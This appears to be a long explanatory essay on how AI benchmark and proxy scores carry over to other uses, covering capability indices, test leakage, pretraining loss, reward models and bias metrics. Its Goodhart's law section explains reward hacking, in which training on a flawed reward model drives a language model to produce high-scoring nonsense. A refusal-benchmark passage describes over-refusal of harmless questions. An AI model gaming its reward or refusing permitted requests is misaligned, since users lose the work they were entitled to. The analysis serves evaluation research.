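The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to estimate the general factor directly. The research group Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that relates a model's overall capability to its expected score:

$$\text{expected score of model } i \text{ on benchmark } j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j (C_i - D_j)}}$$

$C_i$ is the capability of the model, $D_j$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha_j$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score would be 50 percent for a model with a capability of 150, 73 percent for one at 160, and 12 percent for one at 130. Models at 200 and 210 would both score above 99 percent, so their scores would barely distinguish them.

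Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which lets it compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test links the two models, and the estimates for the easy and hard tests follow from the models' scores on them. Educational testers use the same idea, called item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, notes that Anthropic used it in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview.

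Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the data can't determine where the scale starts. They can't determine the size of a unit either. Epoch fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A value is meaningful only in comparison with other values, and a model's value can shift when Epoch adds results for other models. At the launch of the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the length of the tasks models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

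A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Epoch uses some scores reported by developers, who may have selected them to look good, so it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. It therefore also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general value of 160.

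### Why a score can sort all models but not the best two

A simple model shows how a score can carry over well in one comparison and badly in another. Suppose a model's performance on any task is a weighted sum of its abilities. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the abilities, which records how much each one varies across the models under comparison and how much they vary together. A proxy measure gives the abilities the weights $a$, and a use gives them the weights $b$. The covariance between the proxy and the use is then $a^\top S b$. Dividing by their standard deviations gives the correlation:

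$$\rho = \frac{a^\top S b}{\sqrt{(a^\top S a)(b^\top S b)}}$$

Suppose an exam depends only on reasoning, while contract review depends only on careful reading of long documents. Each ability is the sum of a shared general factor and a separate part of its own. Across all models, from tiny ones to the best, the general factor has a variance of 9 and each separate part has a variance of 1. Each ability then has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 9, so the correlation between the exam and contract review is 9/10.

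Now suppose the firm looks only at the leading models. They are all strong, so the general factor varies little among them, with a variance of only 0.5. The separate parts still have a variance of 1, so each ability has a variance of 1.5. The correlation is therefore 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, even though the exam and the work are the same as before. Similarly, height is a fair guide to who plays basketball well among all adults, but a much poorer one among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

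If the abilities follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model with the higher exam score is also better at contract review is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This is 86 percent for two models picked at random from the whole range, but only 61 percent for two leading models. A coin toss would give 50 percent.

The weights a test gives to different abilities also matter far more among the leading models. Across all models, a test that weights reasoning and reading equally has a correlation of 0.97 with contract review, slightly higher than the exam's 0.9. Among the leading models, its correlation is 0.82, compared with the exam's 0.33. A firm that only wants to rule out weak models can use almost any general test, but to choose between strong ones it needs a test that includes the ability its work depends on.

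The variances in this example are invented, and real tasks may not be simple sums of abilities. A model that reads badly might fail at contract review however well it reasons. But the formula does show that a correlation from a published study applies only to a similar range of models. The 84 models in the BenchPress data range from Llama 3.2 1B, which can run on a phone, to GPT-5.5. Such a wide sample is useful for finding a general factor, but not for testing whether that factor separates the two best models.

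### Do tests with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used 53 models' answers on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks of the same concept agree with each other more than with benchmarks of other concepts. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks covered four kinds of capability, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven kinds of safety, such as bias and refusing harmful requests.

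Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four on which the rankings seemed to depend on how the models formatted their answers. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how well the two rankings of the models agreed. Where possible, they also looked at the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict hidden results in two ways, once by giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once by giving it a separate ability for each. If the separate abilities predict much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

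Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly, and many pairs of tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. An official who learns that a model did well on one bias test therefore can't assume it would do well on another. Low correlations don't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because a safety concept can have several parts. For example, a model that avoids stereotypes about women may still repeat stereotypes about immigrants.

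The capability tests had the opposite problem. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other, and of the four capability labels, only summarization was distinct from the others. Predictions of individual answers confirmed this for reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues scored these predictions by how often a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one. Using separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test raised the score by about 1 percentage point, slightly less than using separate abilities for two reasoning tests.

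This finding supports both sides of the dispute. If most capability tests rank models alike, a general score is a reasonable guide to many of them. But a high score on a "reasoning" test isn't evidence about reasoning in particular, since a knowledge test would have ranked the models in much the same order.

The bias test BBQ appears to measure reasoning more than bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may simply reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, with a difference of 0.15 between the average correlations. Developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a better score at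 launch may mean only that the new model reasons better.

The way a test is built can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Within one benchmark, rankings for racial bias and gender bias agreed more closely than gender bias rankings from different benchmarks did. In another comparison, tests that used a language model to mark free-form answers mostly agreed with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. Two tests may therefore agree because they share a format, and such agreement is weak evidence of how models will perform on a task with a different format.

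Some labels did match separate abilities. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the tests of refusal and over-refusal ranked them in nearly opposite ways. Modeling the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by about 6 percentage points, the most for any pair of concepts. In the correlation model, caution has a positive weight in the refusal test and a negative weight in the over-refusal test. A legal charity that chose a model for its high refusal score could get one that refuses harmless questions about evictions.

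Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing the tests. They acknowledge that this factor may account for much of the agreement between capability tests, so it could hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. Their findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that they reflect only one generation of models.

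### Leading models on mathematics and software

In autumn 2026, two models had similar overall scores but different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A software company that chose the model with the higher overall score would have picked the weaker one for its own work, at least by Epoch's tests.

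Anthropic's models had shown this pattern for some time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores would suggest, and worse on mathematics, though the gap in mathematics had nearly closed in some recent versions. Coding and competition mathematics were also at opposite ends of the second factor in the BenchPress data. These differences between developers therefore seem to last, and a buyer can take them into account.

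The overall lead was small enough to depend on the date. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Fable 5.1 stood at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place. These four models score more than 35 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the general factor easily separates it from any of them but is little help in choosing among the four.

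Changing the weights of an index can also remove a lead. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in its Intelligence Index twice in about a week. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives the scores. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 before the changes and by 57 to 55 after the first, and the two tied at 53 after the second. The models had not changed. Fable was still stronger on knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra on automating workflows and on software tasks in a command-line terminal.

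That last result seems to conflict with Epoch's, which had Fable ahead on software engineering. The two models had the same score on a coding comparison that Artificial Analysis published the same month. "Software engineering" covers many kinds of work, so even a score for a single field may not carry over to a particular company's code.

### Leaked questions and unequal preparation

A ranking can also fail to carry over because some models were trained on more material that helps with the test. The most obvious cause is *leakage*, when test questions end up in a model's training data. As with the past law-exam questions, newer models and those trained on more web pages have had more chances to learn the answers.

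Testers can detect leakage by writing new questions to match the old ones. Bommarito cites GSM1k, a new version of the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Developers try to prevent leakage by searching their training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. But this misses reworded questions, and a model can learn the answers from those too.

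Even without leakage, developers can train a model on the type of task in a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating. A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice science questions to the training data has broken no rule, and the model may really become better at answering them. But if a rival developer did not do this, the difference between the two models' scores partly reflects how they were trained for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent superiority of some model families comes from such differences in training.

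Their remedy is to train every model on the same task data just before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model further on each benchmark's practice questions, which produced 1,464 versions, and tested every version on questions it had not seen.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average tau was 0.52, so two tests agreed on about 76 percent of pairs. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88 percent of pairs. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests, and went from 0.55 to 0.84 for the two mathematics tests. A single factor explained 70 percent of the variance in scores before the training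 and 86 percent after it.

The extra training seems to have revealed existing differences between the models rather than simply making them more alike. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this. Before any extra training, they measured how well each model predicted the next words in new documents. For models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the later test rankings, with an average tau of 0.78.

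These results suggest that some apparent differences in ability are differences in preparation. But the models tested had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That 200-fold range is far wider than the range among leading models, and under the correlation model a general factor should dominate such a group. It is not yet known whether equal preparation would also make the rankings of the best models agree across tasks.

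Whether a score carries over to other tasks is hard to test, because some companies don't allow outsiders to train their models, and many newer benchmarks have no practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that would remove the second obstacle. It trains each model on one example and then lets the model practise on the rest of the benchmark, without a separate training set. The method also brought the rankings on two mathematics tests closer together.

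The software around models can differ just as much as their training. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how quickly AI systems learn unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that other developers can't use. With the test's standard software it scored 62.7 percent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Comparing the higher figure with a rival's score on the standard software would be misleading.

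Whether a reader should correct for unequal preparation depends on the use. A company that plans to train a model on its own data wants to know which model will be best after that training, and comparing models after equal preparation is designed to show this. The law firm will use a model without further training. If a developer has already trained its model on thousands of contract reviews, the firm benefits from that training and should not remove its effect from the comparison. The firm should worry, though, about training that helps only with the exam.

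### Common ground

Neither side of this dispute thinks that score levels carry over to other tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt limit their claim to benchmarks as a tool for scientific progress and warn against applying it to scores used to measure what a model can do. Desai and colleagues accept that a dominant general ability may run through many tests. Both positions are compatible with the view that general scores separate strong models from weak ones but are of little help in comparing close rivals or in judging traits, such as bias, that may not improve with general ability.

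How large a lead must be to carry over to another task depends on how much models differ in their separate abilities. In the invented example with the whole range of models, one unit is the standard deviation of each ability's separate part. A model that leads on the exam by 5 units has a 99 percent chance of being better at contract review, and a model that leads by 1 unit has a 68 percent chance. A launch table doesn't show these chances, but someone with results for a dozen models on two tests can check how often a lead of a given size on one test went with a lead on the other.

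The firm can therefore drop models that are far behind on several general tests, unless one of them specialises in law. It should treat the rest as tied and compare them on the abilities its work needs, or on the work itself. The model that ranks first on a general index may still do inadequate work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the top two models on Epoch's index on tasks from Epoch's staff, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

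## When a measure made for one job is reused for another

People often reuse a measure that has worked well, because they already have it and a new one would take time and money to develop. A good record in the first job is some evidence that the measure will work in the second, but only if both jobs depend on the same thing. AI researchers have tested how well reuse works for the measures they use to steer pretraining, score models' answers and look for bias. Each has sometimes worked in a second job and sometimes misled, and the experiments give a fair idea of when.

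### Pretraining loss and the fine-tuned model

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Many developers then add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change.

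Pretraining a very large model can take months, so developers need a running measure of how it is going. The main one is the *loss* on text held back from training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token $x_i$ that actually came next, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Some researchers report the *perplexity*, $e^L$, instead. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Loss works well for its original purpose because it falls reliably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Developers also give the unfinished model ordinary test questions, often with a few solved examples in the prompt, and call the results *few-shot* scores.

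The second job is choosing which pretrained model to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers published copies from many points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the later copies did better on every test. Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned the copies on the same instruction data, choosing the best settings for each. Afterward, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2 percent worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

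To find out why, the researchers added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it makes a long-trained model forget more. At first the gains from extra pretraining outweigh this, but eventually they may not. Loss measures a model as it is, so it doesn't show how the model will respond to being changed, which is what matters for the second job. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may start later in larger models.

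*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces much of the damage to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the loss. In two models trained at a constant rate for most of pretraining, sensitivity to small parameter changes stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of them, forgetting jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained for longer were more fragile, so training length probably matters too.

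Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rate directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with a constant rate and with several shrinking rates, then fine-tuned every model. The table compares the constant rate with the best shrinking rate on each measure.

| Model size | Pretraining loss | Test scores before fine-tuning | Test scores after fine-tuning |
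|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 worse | 1.7 points worse | 0.3 points better |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 worse | 0.8 points worse | 1.1 points better |

A developer who chose by loss or early test scores would have picked the wrong model at both sizes. A lead of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the constant rate also led after fine-tuning in four other comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

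Fragility can't explain every such failure. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models pretrained on EEG recordings of brain activity. As one model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05 to 57.07 percent. Another model also got worse at its tasks as its loss fell, even though the researchers kept its parameters fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. This model seems to have improved at its pretraining task by learning things that didn't help with the other tasks.

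Loss is an even worse guide when the candidates are the same size but were pretrained differently. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a billion-parameter model using different data mixtures and training tasks, then compared all 1,225 pairs. The variant with the better perplexity was also better after fine-tuning in only 33 to 38 percent of pairs, depending on the type of task, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because some variants were trained to fill gaps in a text, a skill that next-token perplexity doesn't measure. When perplexity was measured on gap-filling instead, the variant with the better perplexity was also better after fine-tuning in 61 to 70 percent of pairs.

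Few-shot scores predicted the outcome correctly in 44 to 77 percent of pairs. The best predictor was the few-shot score on questions that came with documents, which was correct at least 70 percent of the time for all three types of task. The few-shot score on questions answered from memory was correct only 47 percent of the time, even when predicting the results of fine-tuning on that same type of question.

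### When loss does predict the result

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that loss was a much better predictor of later performance. They pretrained models of several sizes on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after this training. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a lot. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern across copies saved at 14 points in its pretraining.

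This is consistent with the OLMo result. The mathematics model was trained on at most 200 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount at which the problem appeared in OLMo-1B. Shen and colleagues also tested the models only on the kind of task they had just been trained on, so the tests would not have detected any loss of other skills.

It also helps that the models in each of these comparisons learned from the same kind of data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss tracks capability across changes in size, design and settings as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. When the data differ, the result can depend on which text is used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss on C4's text, the RedPajama models were better at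 answering questions in a conversation, but at a given loss on computer code, the C4 models were better. They also examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

How well the pretraining data match the task also matters. According to *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), loss kept falling as researchers added pretraining data, but translation quality after fine-tuning sometimes did not improve. This happened only when the data were a poor match for the translation task.

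Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning can also use a measure that takes little compute, the chance that the pretrained model solves a task at least once in several tries. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models that scored higher on this measure before reinforcement learning generally scored higher after it. This makes sense because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, and there is nothing to reward if the model never produces one. Average loss can hide the difference between a model that occasionally succeeds and one that never does, because it depends on every token and most tokens have little to do with solving the task.

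### Ranking answers and training on the scores

Many developers use a second model, called a *reward model*, to score a language model's answers. They train it on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. The difference between its scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ for two answers gives the probability that a person would prefer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new answer pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher.

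Accuracy is a good measure for *best-of-N sampling*, in which the language model writes N answers and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This only requires the reward model to rank the answers correctly, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at it. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that, among imperfect reward models, those with higher scores on its benchmark produced larger best-of-N gains on code and mathematics problems. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also report a strong correlation between scores on their benchmark and best-of-N results. In most of that benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four.

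Developers also use reward models for training, where ranking answers in the right order isn't enough. Suppose a language model writes a good answer half the time, a mediocre one half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers as follows.

| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 0.99 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 |

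Both reward models put the answers in the right order, so both are perfect for best-of-N. But the basic training method raises the chance of an answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. A good answer beats the average by 0.5 with the first reward model and by 0.005 with the second, so the second's initial push towards good answers is a hundred times weaker. The second model's large difference in reward is between the answers the language model writes and one it doesn't.

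Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the spread of rewards among the answers a language model is likely to write. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is therefore ten times longer.

They then tried this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. On Pythia's own answers, the sixth was 100 percent accurate, compared with 59 to 66 percent for the other five, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63. Measured by ArmoRM's scores, Pythia improved much more slowly with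 the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the five imitations worked better than ArmoRM's own scores.

The sixth reward model is a contrived example, but real ones have shown a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained several language models with four public reward models. Malik and colleagues found that results can get significantly worse if the reward model and the language model don't come from the same base model. A single ranking can't show which reward model suits which language model, although Malik and colleagues still found their benchmark a helpful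 signal for training.

A reward model still needs to be accurate. One of the four public reward models had the highest reward variance for every language model, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores. The answers did not improve correspondingly, as measured by ArmoRM, because the reward model was often wrong.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. This happens because measuring with a proxy and optimising for it are different uses. A proxy used to measure cases as they come only has to be right about most of them, but people who optimise for it look for the highest scores, including any it gives by mistake.

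Suppose a reward model's scores reflect quality for 999 in every 1,000 of a model's answers, but the remaining one is a long, confident muddle that it scores above all the others. The reward model is equally accurate on these answers however its scores are used, but the error matters more in some uses than in others. A tester estimating average quality will hardly notice it. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of four answers will get a muddle 0.4 percent of the time, and someone who picks from 1,000 will get one 63 percent of the time. Training on the scores can make muddles most of what the model writes, because training makes it write more of whatever scored highest.

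Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, long training on an imitation reward model made ArmoRM's scores level off early, and sometimes fall. Developers commonly limit the damage by stopping training after a few passes through the data. The perfectly accurate reward model ranked everything correctly, so it had no mistakes to exploit, but training with it was slow.

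People can produce the same effect without a reward model. Developers shrink the learning rate because this lowers the loss, but Yano and colleagues' results suggest that they have been giving up some final quality by doing so. A law firm might score contract reviews against a list of twenty risky clauses, which works well for comparing models whose developers have never seen the list. If a vendor trains its model on the list, the model may learn to comment on all twenty clauses in every contract and miss a twenty-first that matters more.

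A measure becomes misleading faster when there are more ways to score well without doing the task well. The chess models got a reward only if every move matched the puzzle's solution, so there were few ways to do this. If essays are scored on how helpful they seem, there are many more ways to get a high score without writing a helpful essay.

### Word associations and biased decisions

Older language software represents each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, measures how close the embeddings of different groups of words are, such as whether women's names are closer than men's names to words about family. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes WEAT as a good way to study bias in the texts people write. But researchers had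 also started using such scores to judge whether software built on the embeddings would treat people unfairly.

The paper compared WEAT scores with two measures of fairness in working systems, across several tasks and languages. One measure compares groups by the share of true cases the system detects, and the other by the share of its positive decisions that are correct. Bias in the embeddings correlated positively with bias in the systems only in very restricted settings. In many others there was no correlation, or a negative one.

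One reason is that WEAT's standard word lists may have little to do with the words that matter in a given application. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests themselves. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias in working out whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to. It still had little or no correlation with bias in detecting hate speech, perhaps because hate-speech detectors also learn from human-labelled examples, and those labels can be biased too. Even in the pronoun task, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 between groups on a scale from 0 to 1, which a team relying on that score would have missed.

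A correlation between two measures can also depend on taking both from the same dataset. Earlier research measured gender bias inside language models and bias in their use on one dataset, and found a strong link between the two. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured the internal bias on a different dataset, and that measurement explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in the bias in use.

Results for tests of whole sentences are mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to guess people's occupations from short biographies. Some association tests correlated strongly with bias in the guesses, but CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, correlated less strongly. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only five models.

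Goodhart's law applies again when people try to lower the scores. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a survey of methods for removing bias, in which better scores on CrowS-Pairs and a similar test could come with changes in the model's general ability with language. A model that can't distinguish likely sentences from unlikely ones has no preference for stereotyped ones, so poor language ability alone can make it look fair.

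Tests for current chatbots can be just as unlike a real decision. In one, a model guesses from details such as race, gender, age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and differences between groups count as unfair. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this one, and that its rankings were more strongly related to those on knowledge tests than to those on other bias tests. This may be because models that have learned more about real differences in income show larger gaps between groups. An employer who wants help with job applications would learn more by giving the model identical applications under different names.

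### Questions to ask before reusing a measure

- Does the new job need the same information as the old one? It may need the size of the differences as well as the order, or evidence that a problem is absent, which few tests can give.

- What will happen to the system between the measurement and the use? If someone will fine-tune it or train it on labelled cases, measure again afterwards. When there are too many candidates for that, use the early measure to drop the weakest. Zeng and colleagues found that a combination of early measures still got about a quarter of pairs wrong, but was useful for picking out a few promising models.

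- Do your candidates differ in the same way as those in the study that supports the measure? Evidence from models of many sizes says little about two models of the same size with different training data.

- Will anyone try to raise the score? If so, keep a second measure that they can't see or train on, and check whether the two still rise together.

- Is there an equally cheap measure that is closer to the new job? For reinforcement learning, it could be success in several tries instead of loss. For bias, it could be the same test with words from the application.

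- How would you find out that the measure had failed? A developer could fine-tune ten separate pairs of models and count how often the measure had picked the better one. A coin toss would be right eight or more times out of ten only about 5 percent of the time, so a result that good is real evidence for the measure. With six out of ten, the developer still doesn't know.

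## Covering many uses and combining their scores

A developer choosing a pretrained model to fine-tune has one use in mind, but a ministry that wants a single model for forty departments has hundreds, including some that don't exist yet. To evaluate models for many uses, testers assemble a *battery*, a collection of tests whose results they combine into one score. Their choices about which tasks to include and how much each one counts favour some uses over others.

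### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues argue that the makers of "general" benchmarks choose their contents arbitrarily. They compare these benchmarks to the museum in a 1974 children's book, from which they take their title. In the book, Grover, a Muppet from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room, a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

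GLUE's makers chose its tasks from their colleagues' proposals, dropping those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They didn't start from a theory of what understanding involves, which is a reason to doubt that GLUE tests general language understanding. The remaining tasks didn't explore how context changes what people mean, and they didn't handle negation properly. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures for words like "wedding" and "spice".

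Raji and colleagues argue that adding what a benchmark is missing would not fix it. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, so a test could in principle cover much of it. But GLUE also tests knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit.

Adding tests also changes how much the existing ones count. If one of ten tests is about coding and someone adds ten more coding tests, coding goes from 10 percent of the average to 55 percent, though nobody may have decided that it matters that much. A larger battery has a less noisy average, and a model can't get a high score with a single skill, but the score still depends on which tasks somebody chose.

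Raji and colleagues propose using benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as audits, error analysis and systematically designed test items. This is good advice for a law firm but less help to the ministry, which still has to pick one model for forty departments and needs a way to combine the results.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996, is a mathematical version of the problem. When performance is averaged evenly over all possible tasks, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen.

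Suppose a program has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and has to predict the next three. There are eight possible combinations of answers, and an even average over all possible tasks counts each equally. Whatever the program predicts, it will get all three right for one combination, two right for three, one right for another three, and none right for the last, so its average score is 1.5 out of 3. A program that finds a pattern in the earlier answers and follows it gets this average, and so does one that always predicts the opposite of that pattern. A program can average more than 1.5 only if some combinations count more than others.

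Any general score therefore contains a set of weights. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make them explicit by defining a model's generality as its average performance over a mix of tasks. For a finite number of tasks, this is

$$E(M) = \sum_t Q(t)\, f_M(t)$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q(t)$ is the share of that task in the mix. Dhar and colleagues prefer this to measuring "intelligence" because it doesn't require assuming a hidden trait or a permanent list of important tasks. Testers only need a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the test. But a ministry and a games studio would want the sample to represent different mixes of tasks. Even with an agreed mix, Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on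 the hardest.

The theorem is less damaging to general scores than it sounds, because most of the tasks it averages over have no pattern connecting old cases to new ones, and nobody wants a computer to do them. The tasks people care about are a tiny part of the total, and they have a lot in common. Contracts, invoices and computer code all come from people describing the same world in a few shared languages, so a model that improves at one often improves at others. The general factor in benchmark scores is evidence of this.

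How closely tasks are related depends on how finely one divides them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed the results of 16 systems on a large collection of tests for AI agents. A single underlying quantity explained 67.1 percent of the variance in scores between whole benchmarks, but only 32.0 percent between individual tasks. Part of the drop is probably due to chance, since a score on one task is noisier than an average over many. But averaging can also hide real differences, which matter if a deployer needs only a few of the tasks in a benchmark.

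The reply to the theorem gives good reason to expect a general score to be informative, but evaluators still have to choose the weights.

### Academic suites, the economy and the frontier

Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) combines many tests and measures qualities such as fairness, robustness and speed as well as accuracy. Its accuracy part had 16 tasks and results for 67 models when Zhang and Hardt (2024) analysed it in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. A suite like this is useful because readers can see the result for each task and metric and ignore those they don't care about. But the mix mostly reflects what researchers find interesting and can mark cheaply. One component, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, and a plain average over them counts abstract algebra as much as business ethics, though few users need the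 two equally.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) instead draws its tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations in those sectors, with 1,320 tasks built from the work of professionals who have an average of 14 years' experience. This approach gives a reason for each task's inclusion that others can check and dispute. It also includes occupations where few people use AI yet.

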